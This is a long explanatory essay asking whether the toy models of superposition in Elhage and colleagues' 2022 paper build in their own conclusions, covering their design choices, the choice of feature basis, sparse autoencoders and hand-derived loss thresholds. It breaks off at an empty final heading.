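# Do toy models of superposition assume what they set out to show?

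## What is a superposition toy model, and what has been concluded from it?

Superposition is the storage of more features in a neural network layer than the layer has dimensions, along directions that overlap. A feature is a property of the input with a numerical value, such as how closely a patch of an image resembles a curve, or whether a word refers to a particular person. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. Researchers would like each neuron to represent one feature, because they could then list a network's features by listing its neurons. Some neurons do, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is one explanation, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each one.

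Nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model, so researchers can't compare their number with the width of a layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), a team from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, avoided this problem by using synthetic data whose features they had chosen themselves. They trained networks on it that were small enough to inspect by eye. Their model is still the standard demonstration of superposition. This control makes the results easy to interpret, but the team also chose how rare the features were and what the training objective was, and these choices may have determined the result.

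### Features, directions and interference

A layer with m units turns each input into m numbers, the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues start from the linear representation hypothesis, that each feature has its own direction in this space. When several features are present, the layer's activity is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Some evidence for the hypothesis is older than the toy models. In word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen".

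An m-dimensional space has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, and a readout along one of these also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it. This is called interference. Two mathematical results suggest that interference could do little harm. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Work in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements if most of the numbers are zero. Neither result shows whether ordinary training would find such an arrangement.

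*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts a definition of superposition that requires the feature directions to overlap and a single decoder to recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. A decoder is a rule that turns hidden activations back into feature values. The survey also explains why polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, are not enough to establish superposition. Suppose a layer stores two features along two perpendicular directions, one per neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. But the directions are still perpendicular, so they do not overlap, and rotating back restores the original values exactly.

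### The standard model

Elhage and colleagues designed their synthetic data to share three properties that they considered important and assumed real features have. The first is that features are sparse, meaning that they are zero on most inputs. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. The second is that features outnumber neurons. The third is that features differ in importance. For a network that must tell dog breeds apart, detecting a floppy ear reduces the error a great deal, while detecting some other feature may hardly reduce it.

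The data are generated according to these assumptions. Each input x is a list of n values, one for each feature. Each feature is independently set to zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so a small p makes the features sparse. In most of the experiments, p is the same for all features. According to a footnote in the paper, the uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice, and an exponential or power-law distribution would also have been natural.

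The network squeezes the n features into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reproduce the input:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction along which the network writes feature i. The readout uses the transpose, Wᵀ, so it reads each feature along the same direction. Researchers call such a readout tied. The bias b adds one adjustable number to each output. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

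Training adjusts W and b to reduce a weighted squared error,

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance weight of feature i. The experimenter chooses it. If I₁ is ten times I₂, the same mistake costs ten times as much on feature 1 as on feature 2.

Elhage and colleagues gave a reason for each part. They made the first step linear because they were testing the hypothesis that features are directions. They tied the readout because this makes clear which direction belongs to which feature, and because they found it works in practice. The bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it has not stored, and a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference. They included the ReLU because real networks pass features through a similar function when computing with them. For comparison, they also trained a linear model, which is the same but without the ReLU.

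"Toy Models of Superposition" describes x as the activity of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, and the toy network as a compressed copy of that larger one. On this interpretation, the features already exist and are separate before the toy network receives them.

### Five features in two dimensions

The paper's first example has five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features are never zero, the trained network gives each of the two most important features its own dimension, at right angles to the other, and doesn't store the remaining three. When each feature is nonzero with probability 0.2, the network stores four features as two pairs. The two features in each pair point in opposite directions, which the paper calls antipodal. At a probability of 0.1, the network stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

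This example shows how a model can recover five values from two numbers. The five directions are 72 degrees apart, each has length 1, and the bias is zero. The overlap of two directions is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions two steps apart. The features are numbered from 1 to 5 around the pentagon, and each active feature has the value 1.

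| Active features | Readout of features 1 to 5 before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, ReLU removes the two large negative errors without distorting the active feature. A negative bias can remove the two smaller positive errors that remain. A bias of −0.45, combined with directions lengthened to 1.20, removes them completely and still returns exactly 1 for feature 1. But it distorts lower values, so a lone feature with the value 0.5 comes back as 0.28. Trained networks learn a milder version of this trade-off, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

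When features 1 and 3 are active together, the readout fails, giving its largest output to feature 2, which is absent. So the pentagon helps only if features are sparse enough that two are rarely active together. About 8% of inputs contain two or more active features at p = 0.1, compared with 81% at p = 0.5.

The pentagon also shows how polysemantic units arise. If the direction of feature 1 lies along the first hidden coordinate, that coordinate takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for features 1 to 5, so it responds to all of them. Strictly speaking, the coordinates in this model are not neurons, because the hidden layer has no activation function and rotating it doesn't change the output.

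### What the experiments found

Elhage and colleagues first compared a linear model with a ReLU network, training both with n = 20 and m = 5 and making each feature 30% less important than the one before. They measured the length of each feature's direction, which is close to 1 if the feature is stored and close to 0 if it is missing, and how much the other directions overlapped with it. The linear model stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the rest, whatever the value of p. This is essentially principal component analysis, the classical method for compressing data with a linear map. The ReLU network did the same when p was 1, but as p fell, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions. The less important features shared space first, in antipodal pairs, and at high sparsity all the features shared space. A network four times as large, with n =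 80 and m = 20, gave similar results.

"Toy Models of Superposition" explains superposition as a trade-off. Storing another feature reduces the error on that feature but adds interference to the others. In a linear network, this interference always adds at least as much error as storing the feature removes. With ReLU, part of the interference causes no error, as the first row of the table shows, and sparsity makes the rest rare.

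The change from one arrangement to another looked abrupt, so the team isolated it in a model with two features and one hidden dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and p from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the others. The second feature was either missing, alone in the hidden dimension, or sharing it with the first feature in an antipodal pair. Sharp boundaries separated the combinations that produced each outcome. The paper calls this a phase change, meaning only that the best arrangement changes discontinuously, not that the change meets the stricter definition used in physics.

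The most surprising finding was geometric. With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the directions did not spread out haphazardly. They formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured this with a quantity they named feature dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of direction i and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. It expresses what fraction of a dimension a feature has to itself. A member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon each feature scores 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5, as one would expect when five features share two dimensions equally. The measured values clustered at such fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a solid called the square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons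 that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. During training, features jumped between these fractions, and the loss dropped suddenly as they did so.

The team also made small changes to the set-up. In one experiment they put a ReLU on the hidden layer too, which turns its coordinates into proper neurons. With ten features and five neurons, this network had only single-feature neurons when p was above about 0.5 and only polysemantic ones when p was 0.08 or less. In other runs they made features occur together, or trained the network to output the absolute value of each feature instead of a copy. They also attacked the basic model with adversarial examples, small changes to the input designed to cause the largest possible error, and found that its vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

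Researchers at three other organisations reproduced parts of the work from an early draft: Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research, Tom McGrath at DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI. They wrote their own code, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the results. Their replications cannot test whether the results depend on the design, because they used the same one.

### How far the authors thought it reached

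Elhage and colleagues described their paper as a direct demonstration of superposition in "a relatively natural setup", which suggested that it might also occur in practice. But they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guessed that superposition itself would carry over, along with the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons and perhaps the link to adversarial examples. They considered the geometry and the training dynamics "much more uncertain". They were most doubtful about the geometry, which seemed to them "too elegant to be true" and probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. They listed "How realistic are these toy models?" among their open questions.

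They checked the model's predictions against what interpretability researchers had already seen in real networks. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers contain more polysemantic neurons than early ones. This fits the toy model's prediction that rarer features share more, since later layers plausibly detect rarer features. The other matches they listed also concern polysemantic neurons. The check is fairly weak, because a plain rotation can produce polysemantic neurons without any superposition.

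### What others have built on it

Later researchers have relied a good deal on this small network. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, a research programme from 2026, credits the exploration of superposition with leading to sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few learned directions, and interpretability researchers use them to look for features in language models. If superposition did not describe language models well, researchers would lose one of the main reasons for using sparse autoencoders. The same paper approvingly describes the toy model as a setting "designed to encourage superposition implicitly", a description that a sceptic could cite as an objection.

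Toy models have also been used to study scaling laws, the regular way in which a language model's error falls as the model grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a similar toy model with 10,240 features, in which the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/m when superposition is strong. Fitting the same relation to openly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91, where the toy model predicts 1. Shi and colleagues regard this as support for a connection whose mechanism nobody has yet established. That seems right, because an exponent near 1 could have other causes.

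In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) kept the original network and data rule almost unchanged, with all features equally important and taking values between 0 and 2. They trained the network on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active per input. Narrow networks stored some features and left out others, even though all the features were statistically identical. Above a critical width, every feature received a direction. That width grows roughly as np × log(1/p), where n is the number of features and p is the probability that each one is active. Guo, Liu and Gore present the result as a step towards understanding how representations scale in large models.

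In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, the mathematicians Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) call the 2022 network "rather natural and simple". They study a close relative of it with positive and negative inputs, no bias and a power function in place of ReLU, and prove that overlapping directions give a lower loss than perpendicular ones when features are sparse and numerous enough.

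Anthropic researchers Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) also reused the model in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They reinterpreted it as a very simple circuit that copies its input, and studied the spurious connections that compression creates between features. They warned readers to place low confidence in their preliminary results. A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, reports such connections in a one-layer network trained on text. One promotes "utions" after "IN", a sequence that never occurs in the training data.

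### The choices behind the result

All of this depends on nine main design choices, each of which another experimenter could make differently. Some of the choices are interdependent. For example, a ReLU readout suits features that are never negative, because ReLU cannot output a negative number.

| Choice | In the standard model | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The features themselves | Each is a separate coordinate of the input | Properties that the network must extract from raw data |
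| Sparsity | One value of p, set by hand | Frequencies measured in real data |
| Importance | Weights Iᵢ written into the loss | Importance that follows from a task |
| Independence | Each feature is drawn separately | Features that tend to occur together |
| Non-negativity | Values between 0 and 1 | Values of either sign |
| Tied readout | The encoder's weights, transposed | A decoder with weights of its own |
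| ReLU | Applied to the output | No activation function, or a different one |
| Squared error | Penalty grows with the square of the mistake | Another penalty |
| Copying task | The target is the input itself | A target that the network must compute |

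## In what sense could such a model assume its own conclusion?

An experiment is circular when its conclusion is among its assumptions. Elhage and colleagues fixed much of their toy model by hand, but whether this makes the result circular depends on the claim it is used to support. Researchers have used it to support three. The weakest is that superposition is possible, meaning that ordinary training can produce a network that stores more features than it has dimensions and recovers them. A stronger claim is that training favours superposition under stated conditions, such as sparse features and a ReLU readout. The strongest is that real networks, including language models, use superposition.

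### How far the objection reaches

A single example, however artificial, is enough to show that something is possible. Philosophers of science call this a how-possibly explanation, which shows that a mechanism could produce a phenomenon but leaves open whether it does. The experiment could also have failed. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the superposition hypothesis could be "comfortably dismissed" if networks could not represent more features than neurons. Their linear model did fail on the same data and the same copying task, so the data and task alone don't force the result. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a paper on extracting features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, concludes only that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations", and the charge of circularity has little force against so modest a claim.

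The charge of circularity has some force against the claim that training favours superposition. A conditional claim can legitimately choose its conditions. "If features are sparse, a network of this design stores more of them" can be true whether or not real features are sparse. But the standard model imposes all nine of its design choices at once, and varying sparsity and importance shows only that these two matter when the other seven are fixed. The summary "sparsity causes superposition" leaves out most of these conditions.

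The objection is strongest against the claim about real networks, because the assumptions are in dispute there. Applying the result to a language model requires knowing that the model's features are sparse, outnumber its dimensions and correspond to directions. The toy model has all three properties by design. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines superposition for an abstract list of features, and explicitly relies on the linear representation hypothesis to connect that list to properties of real data, such as being written in French. If the hypothesis holds, a network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must use superposition. But we can't use the toy model to find out how many concepts a real network represents, because the experimenter chose the number of features in the toy model.

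The number of features isn't obvious even in principle. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* says that the world might contain 10 million features while a network with a width of 10,000 represents only ten of them. It also argues that models with sparse features imply "by construction" that the world contains a great many. Suppose a library's books come in three genres and four languages. Two features, genre and language, are enough to describe each book, and both apply to every book. The sparse description uses seven features, such as "is fantasy" and "is in Hindi", each of which is absent from most books. The post still considers the sparsity assumption fairly justifiable, and says that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

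Other assessments make a similar distinction between toy models and real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact". *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that grades the superposition hypothesis against criteria from philosophy of science and several other fields, rates it "validated" in toy models but only "proposed" to "causally suggestive" in real ones. Its main reason is underdetermination, meaning that the same observation fits several explanations. If a sparse autoencoder finds more directions than a layer has neurons, superposition may be the cause, but the network may instead encode the same information redundantly, or the autoencoder may have been built with too many directions.

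### Stipulated, derivable or dependent on training

The three claims concern what people conclude from the toy model. The individual findings also differ in how much the setup has already decided.

A finding is stipulated if the setup makes it true for every W and b, so that training contributes nothing to it. One can test for this by checking whether the finding holds in untrained networks with random weights. The claim that features correspond to directions is stipulated, because h = Wx gives each feature a column of W before training begins. The size of the interference is also stipulated. Before the bias and the ReLU, feature j adds (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ to the readout of feature i, so interference is always proportional to the overlap of the two directions. *Case Study* counts the close match between predicted and measured interference in the theory's favour, but any network of this design would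 have produced that match.

A finding is derivable if it follows from the data, the architecture and the loss without any training. One can test this by working out which weights give the lowest loss, either by algebra or by comparing candidates. Shi and colleagues give a small case with one hidden dimension and two independent features, each of which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A network that stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second has an expected error of p, because it misses the second feature whenever that feature is active. A network that stores the two in opposite directions and reads them with a ReLU fails only when both are active, and then it misses both, so its expected error is 2p². Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2. A derivable result can still be informative, as any theorem can. But if a trained network reaches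 the same answer, that is evidence about training and doesn't support the assumptions.

A finding depends on training if it changes with the random starting weights, the optimiser or the length of training while the data, architecture and loss stay fixed. Olah and colleagues trained two copies of the model from different random seeds, with n = 100, m = 20 and p = 0.02, and compared the entries of WᵀW. The entries that connect each feature to its own output were clearly positive in both copies. The entries that connect different features were unrelated between the copies, so which features interfered with each other depended on the random seed.

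The way researchers select runs can hide this kind of dependence. For their network with a ReLU on the hidden layer, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of each model they displayed and showed the one with the lowest loss. They report that typical solutions were often similar. Still, the procedure is better suited to finding the best arrangement than to showing what an ordinary run produces.

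### The features are the experimenter's coordinates

The most basic thing the experimenter stipulates is the list of features. The experimenter chooses the coordinates in which the data is written, and the loss sums the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over those coordinates. Researchers use the "ground truth" features of a toy model to mean this input basis.

Elhage and colleagues justified this by how they defined a feature. They considered three definitions and wrote the paper with one in mind: a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objects that this definition makes sense only if such properties exist and large networks give each one its own neuron. The toy model cannot test either condition because it starts from data that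 satisfy both.

The hidden activations are compatible with other lists of features. Take two features, x₁ and x₂, and define their sum s = x₁ + x₂ and their difference d = x₁ − x₂. Then

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ = s(W₁ + W₂)/2 + d(W₁ − W₂)/2

Both descriptions express h exactly as a sum of directions multiplied by feature values. The vector is the same in each case, so one can't tell from h which description the experimenter started from.

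Sparsity gives a reason to prefer the original description. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and p = 0.1, the original description has 0.2 active features per input on average. The alternative has 0.38, because the sum and the difference are both non-zero whenever either original feature is active. When p = 1, both descriptions always have two active features, so the advantage disappears. In experiments with equally important features, Elhage and colleagues found that when the features were never zero, nothing privileged the feature basis and the network used arbitrary directions. Squared error with equal importance weights doesn't single out a basis either, because its total stays the same under any rotation of the axes. Unequal importance weights and the output ReLU can, but the basis they single out is the experimenter's, because the experimenter applies them coordinate by coordinate.

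With many independent, sparse features, the original basis is often recoverable. In a comment published alongside "Toy Models of Superposition", Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge describe generating data from sparse combinations of known directions, then training a simple sparse autoencoder that learned almost identical directions. However, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that autoencoders set to allow the wrong number of active features per input learn directions that mix several features. Optimising for sparsity favours the description with the least activity, which matches the experimenter's only when the experimenter generated the data in a suitable way.

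### When the sparsest description is a different one

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, used coloured shapes to distinguish superposition from composition, in which a representation combines several independent features. A network can represent a red triangle by activating both a "red" direction and a "triangle" direction. It could also represent it with a single "red triangle" direction, which needs only one active feature. In the post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Demian Till argued that the penalty that makes autoencoders sparse may push them towards common combinations of this kind, at the expense of the individual features.

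Other researchers tested the argument on the standard toy network, with n = 4 features and m = 2 hidden dimensions. The features formed two pairs, which can be thought of as red or blue and square or circle, and every input contained exactly one feature from each pair. The trained network stored the members of a pair in opposite directions and placed the two pairs at right angles. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the two hidden coordinates. The autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals between the original directions, which correspond to combinations such as "red square" and "blue circle". When the two active features always had equal values, only one of the five autoencoders they examined closely recovered any of the original directions. When the values were independent, nearly all the autoencoders learned the combinations cleanly.

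The experimenters thought the autoencoders had failed to find the true features. Readers replied that the autoencoders had no information about those features, and that the same activations could have come from a different list of features. The reply is convincing for the version with equal values, where every activation lies on one of two diagonal lines. If both features have the value A, representing the activation takes a total activity of 2A with the original directions but only about 1.41A with a diagonal direction. The experimenters conceded that their intended features were not the true features of that dataset.

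The version with independent values is harder to judge. The activations fill a square evenly, and almost every point needs two active directions under either description, so counting active features doesn't favour either one. But the autoencoder's penalty adds up the sizes of the activities. With values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the total averages 1 for the original directions and about 0.94 for the diagonals. That 6% difference is enough for the penalty to favour the diagonals, but it seems odd to decide what a network's features are by such a small margin.

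The number of features in the example is also unclear. Since red and blue never occur together, one signed number can replace them, positive for red and negative for blue. Another can replace square and circle. The data then have two features, which the network stores at right angles, without overlap. If we count four features instead, their directions overlap and a ReLU recovers every value exactly, so the network meets the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt. The weights and activations are the same in both cases, so whether the network is in superposition depends on how one describes its input.

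This argument doesn't refute the standard results. In the usual data the features are independent, so both members of an opposite pair are sometimes active, and one signed number cannot replace them exactly. The replacement is close when the features are sparse. If each is active with probability p = 0.1, both are active on only 1% of inputs. The pentagon is a better example for defenders of the toy model because its five directions include no opposite pairs, so no such replacement is available.

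One way to settle which features are right is to look at how the rest of the network uses them. The Apollo Research post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help to describe their statistical patterns, from features of the model, which its computations use. If later layers read colour and shape separately, then colour and shape are the model's features, even if their combinations are sparser. Researchers could build an autoencoder that favours separate colours and shapes, but the post calls this "cheating", because they would need to know in advance what the later layers do.

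The toy network's readout has a separate output for each original feature, so the weights after the hidden layer record the experimenter's basis, even though the activations don't. This is because the network was trained to produce outputs in that basis. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and nobody gives it a list of features to reproduce.

### The case for choosing the features in advance

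Defenders of the toy model can accept nearly all of this. Elhage and colleagues could study the toy models because they knew the features. Without a list of features, one cannot say how many a network has stored, how much their directions overlap, or how accurately a decoder recovers them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses this control to test whether superposition causes vulnerability to adversarial examples. Such a test requires changing the amount of superposition and measuring the effect on vulnerability. In a toy model with n = 100 and m = 20, the researchers could measure superposition exactly and increase it by making the features sparser. They could also test whether robustness affects superposition. They note that superposition can't be measured exactly in real models.

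*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* calls the toy model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of humans. The comparison is fair with respect to experimental control, but biologists also have independent evidence that flies and humans share many genes through common descent. A toy network and a language model share linear maps, activation functions and training by gradient descent. The dispute is over whether they also share the kind of features that the experimenter wrote into the toy network's data.

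At least one stipulation, that features correspond to directions, has some support from outside the toy models. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained a language-model architecture to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that a small nonlinear network could recover the state of each square from the model's activations, but a linear readout could not. This looked like evidence against linear features. Chris Olah suggested that the model might be using different features from the ones they had looked for. Neel Nanda, who describes the episode in a comment published with "Toy Models of Superposition", then found that a linear readout works if its target is "my colour" or "the opponent's colour" instead of black or white. The prediction came before the result and could have failed, so the result counts in favour of linearity. The case also shows that whether a network appears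 linear can depend on which features researchers look for.

### Two readings of the same network

The discussion so far has followed Elhage and colleagues, who presented the hidden layer as a store in which features have directions and asked how those directions are arranged. Olah and colleagues offer a second reading, in which the same equations describe a circuit that copies its input. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives WᵀW, an n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is the strength of the connection from input feature j to output feature i. In the ideal circuit, each input feature connects only to its own output, with weight 1. The interference weights are the additional connections that appear when the circuit has to fit into m dimensions.

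Treating the model as a circuit requires specifying in advance what it should compute, in addition to the list of features needed to treat it as a store. Otherwise, we can't say whether a connection is interference or part of the computation. Olah and colleagues offer two main definitions of interference. One compares each observed weight with its ideal value. The other removes a connection and measures how much the loss rises. In one test, the team counted a connection as real if the increase was above 0.0001. Both definitions take far too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model.

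Olah and colleagues also chose their settings to make the toy model resemble what Anthropic had seen in a one-layer language model. They stopped training early because this improved the match. To improve it further, they replaced the copying circuit with a random one, gave the readout its own weights and put 128 features into 16 dimensions. They listed four properties they wanted this version to have and found settings that produced all of them except persistence of the pattern when training runs to convergence. They take the resemblance to suggest that interference weights also occur in real models. The resemblance does show that superposition could produce the patterns in the language model. But because the team searched for settings that reproduced those patterns, finding some is only weak evidence that superposition produces them there.

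## How much of the result can be derived without training anything?

The toy model's loss is an average over a distribution the experimenter chose, so for small networks one can calculate it by hand for any choice of weights. Elhage and colleagues did this for two features and one hidden dimension, the smallest case in which features outnumber dimensions. They compared keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, and storing both in opposite directions.

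### Two features in one dimension

In the standard data, each feature has a mean of p/2 and a mean square of p/3, so its variance is p/3 − p²/4.

Suppose the network keeps feature 1 and drops feature 2, so that W = [1, 0]. It reproduces feature 1 exactly. For feature 2 it can output only a constant, which the bias supplies. The best constant is the mean, and the expected squared error is then the variance:

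cost of keeping one feature = p/3 − p²/4

The antipodal code is W = [1, −1] with zero bias. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When at most one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. When both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. For example, the values 0.7 and 0.3 come back as 0.4 and 0. The smaller of two uniform values has a mean square of 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so

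cost of the antipodal code = p² × (1/6 + 1/6) = p²/3

The antipodal code has a lower loss than keeping one feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, the antipodal code's loss is 0.0033, compared with 0.031 for keeping one feature.

The threshold of 4/7 depends on more than sparsity. In the example from Shi and colleagues, where features are either 0 or 1, the threshold was 1/2, but the network always output 0 for the feature it dropped. If a bias lets it output the mean instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. The bias has a larger effect when the values are uniform. Without it, the network has to output 0 for the dropped feature, which gives a loss of p/3, and the antipodal code has a lower loss at every p below 1. The feature values and the presence of a bias can therefore move the threshold anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

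Importance moves it further. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance I, with I no greater than 1. Dropping the second feature now costs I(p/3 − p²/4). The antipodal code makes an expected error of p²/6 on each feature, so it costs (1 + I)p²/6. The two are equal at

p = 4I/(2 + 5I)

which gives 0.57 for I = 1, 0.44 for I = 0.5 and 0.16 for I = 0.1. If the second feature is the more important one, the network drops the first instead, and the same formula applies with 1/I in place of I. This reproduces the main shape of the trained phase diagram, in which a feature of very unequal importance shares the dimension only when both features are rare.

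At the boundary, the lowest loss switches from one formula to the other. When the features are equally important, the slope of this loss as a function of p drops abruptly from 8/21 to 1/21. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, a physics term for a transition in which one competing state replaces another.

### Solutions outside the list

Comparing three fixed candidates always produces sharp boundaries, because one of the three is best at each point. But a network's weights can take any values. Even the antipodal code improves slightly if both directions are a little longer than 1, and with zero bias this moves the equal-importance threshold from 0.571 to 0.582.

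In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for every possible W in this two-feature model, leaving out the bias. Many of the best solutions resembled the three candidates, though their weights sometimes differed noticeably. In one case, the best weights moved smoothly from one arrangement to another as sparsity changed. McGrath used this smooth change to explain a blurry patch in the trained phase diagram, near the point where its three regions meet.

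McGrath also found a regime missing from the list and called it the "confused feature" regime. When both features are important and often active, the best weights have the same sign and are each close to 1/√2. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could be a solution when the features were uncorrelated.

With W = [1/√2, 1/√2], both outputs equal the average of x₁ and x₂. The expected error is half the mean square of x₁ − x₂, which is p/3 − p²/4. A model with a bias could do equally well by keeping one feature and predicting the other's mean. McGrath's model has no bias, so dropping a feature gives an expected error of p/3, and averaging is always better. Averaging also beats the standard antipodal code when p is above 4/7.

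At some settings McGrath found two separate minima, and near a transition the range of starting weights that led to the better one could be much smaller than the range that led to the other. So even with only two weights to choose, we can't predict where training will end from the lowest loss alone.

### Why a linear readout gains nothing

Without the ReLU, the network's output is WᵀWx + b. The best bias corrects the averages and leaves only the error due to variation around them. If the features are independent and equally important, and each has variance V, the expected loss is

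V × [ Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² ]

The first sum falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second is the interference between them.

The expression in square brackets is the squared distance between WᵀW and the n × n identity matrix, which would copy every feature perfectly. Because WᵀW passes everything through m dimensions, at least n − m of its eigenvalues are zero, and each zero adds 1 to the bracket. The loss therefore can't fall below V(n − m), a value the model can reach by storing m features at right angles and dropping the others. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use the same eigenvalue argument to set a baseline for their model.

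In a linear network, overlapping directions can match the perpendicular solution but never beat it. Take three features in two dimensions. Dropping one and storing the other two at right angles gives a bracket of 1. Storing all three at 120 degrees with length 1 reduces the first sum to zero, but the interference is 6 × (1/2)² = 1.5, so the total is higher. Shortening the directions until their squared length is 2/3 brings the total down to 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, the same as dropping a feature.

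Unequal importance breaks the tie, and the network reaches the lowest loss by storing the m most important features. That loss is V times the sum of the n − m smallest importance weights. This is principal component analysis weighted by importance. Since p affects the loss only through the common factor V, the best linear solution is the same at every level of sparsity, as Elhage and colleagues found.

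A linear readout with its own weights doesn't lower the limit. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of the antipodal code recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Sparsity helps that code only through the ReLU. The derivation relies on the features being independent, because correlated features vary mostly along a few directions, which a linear network can exploit.

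### One active feature at a time

Elhage and colleagues analysed the ReLU model by grouping inputs according to how many features are active:

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + pⁿ Lₙ

Here Lₖ is the average loss on inputs with k active features. When nothing is active, the only possible error comes from a positive bias, so L₀ is the sum of ReLU(bᵢ)². With one active feature, zero bias and equal importance,

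L₁ = (1/3n) Σⱼ [ (1 − ‖Wⱼ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² ]

The factor 1/3 is the mean square of an active feature. Apart from the constants, this is the linear formula with a ReLU applied to each overlap. The ReLU removes the loss from negative overlaps and leaves the loss from positive overlaps unchanged.

In m dimensions, at most 2m features can have directions with no positive overlap, and m antipodal pairs reach that maximum. The limit in a plane is four, so among five directions at least two must be within 72 degrees of each other. A negative bias therefore helps the pentagon but not two antipodal pairs.

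Different antipodal pairs are perpendicular, so a pair produces an error only when both of its own members are active, regardless of which other features are active. Storing 2m features as m pairs gives an expected loss of mp²/3, and keeping only m of them gives m(p/3 − p²/4). The threshold is again p = 4/7, so the two-feature calculation applies at any width if these are the only two options.

For other arrangements, L₁ describes the whole loss well only if np is small, not just p. With five features and p = 0.1, four in five of the non-empty inputs contain a single active feature, but with 400 features and p = 0.01, 91% of inputs contain two or more. Elhage and colleagues point out that trained networks often sort features into small groups that interfere only within the group, which makes the one-feature term more important. The expansion doesn't imply this grouping.

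Guo and colleagues study the opposite case, with about 50 active features per input, where they cannot calculate the loss exactly. They still compare the loss from storing a feature with the loss from dropping it. The loss from dropping it is again exactly its variance. To estimate the loss from storing it, they assume that all the stored directions have equal length and treat the interference as Gaussian noise. They set the strength of the noise from the smallest average overlap the geometry allows, which in a narrow network is close to that of random directions. The predictions follow the trained networks well, although the predicted loss is slightly too high when the network stores every feature. The critical width they report is therefore an approximation supported by experiments rather than a theorem about the toy model.

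### An assumption missing from the list

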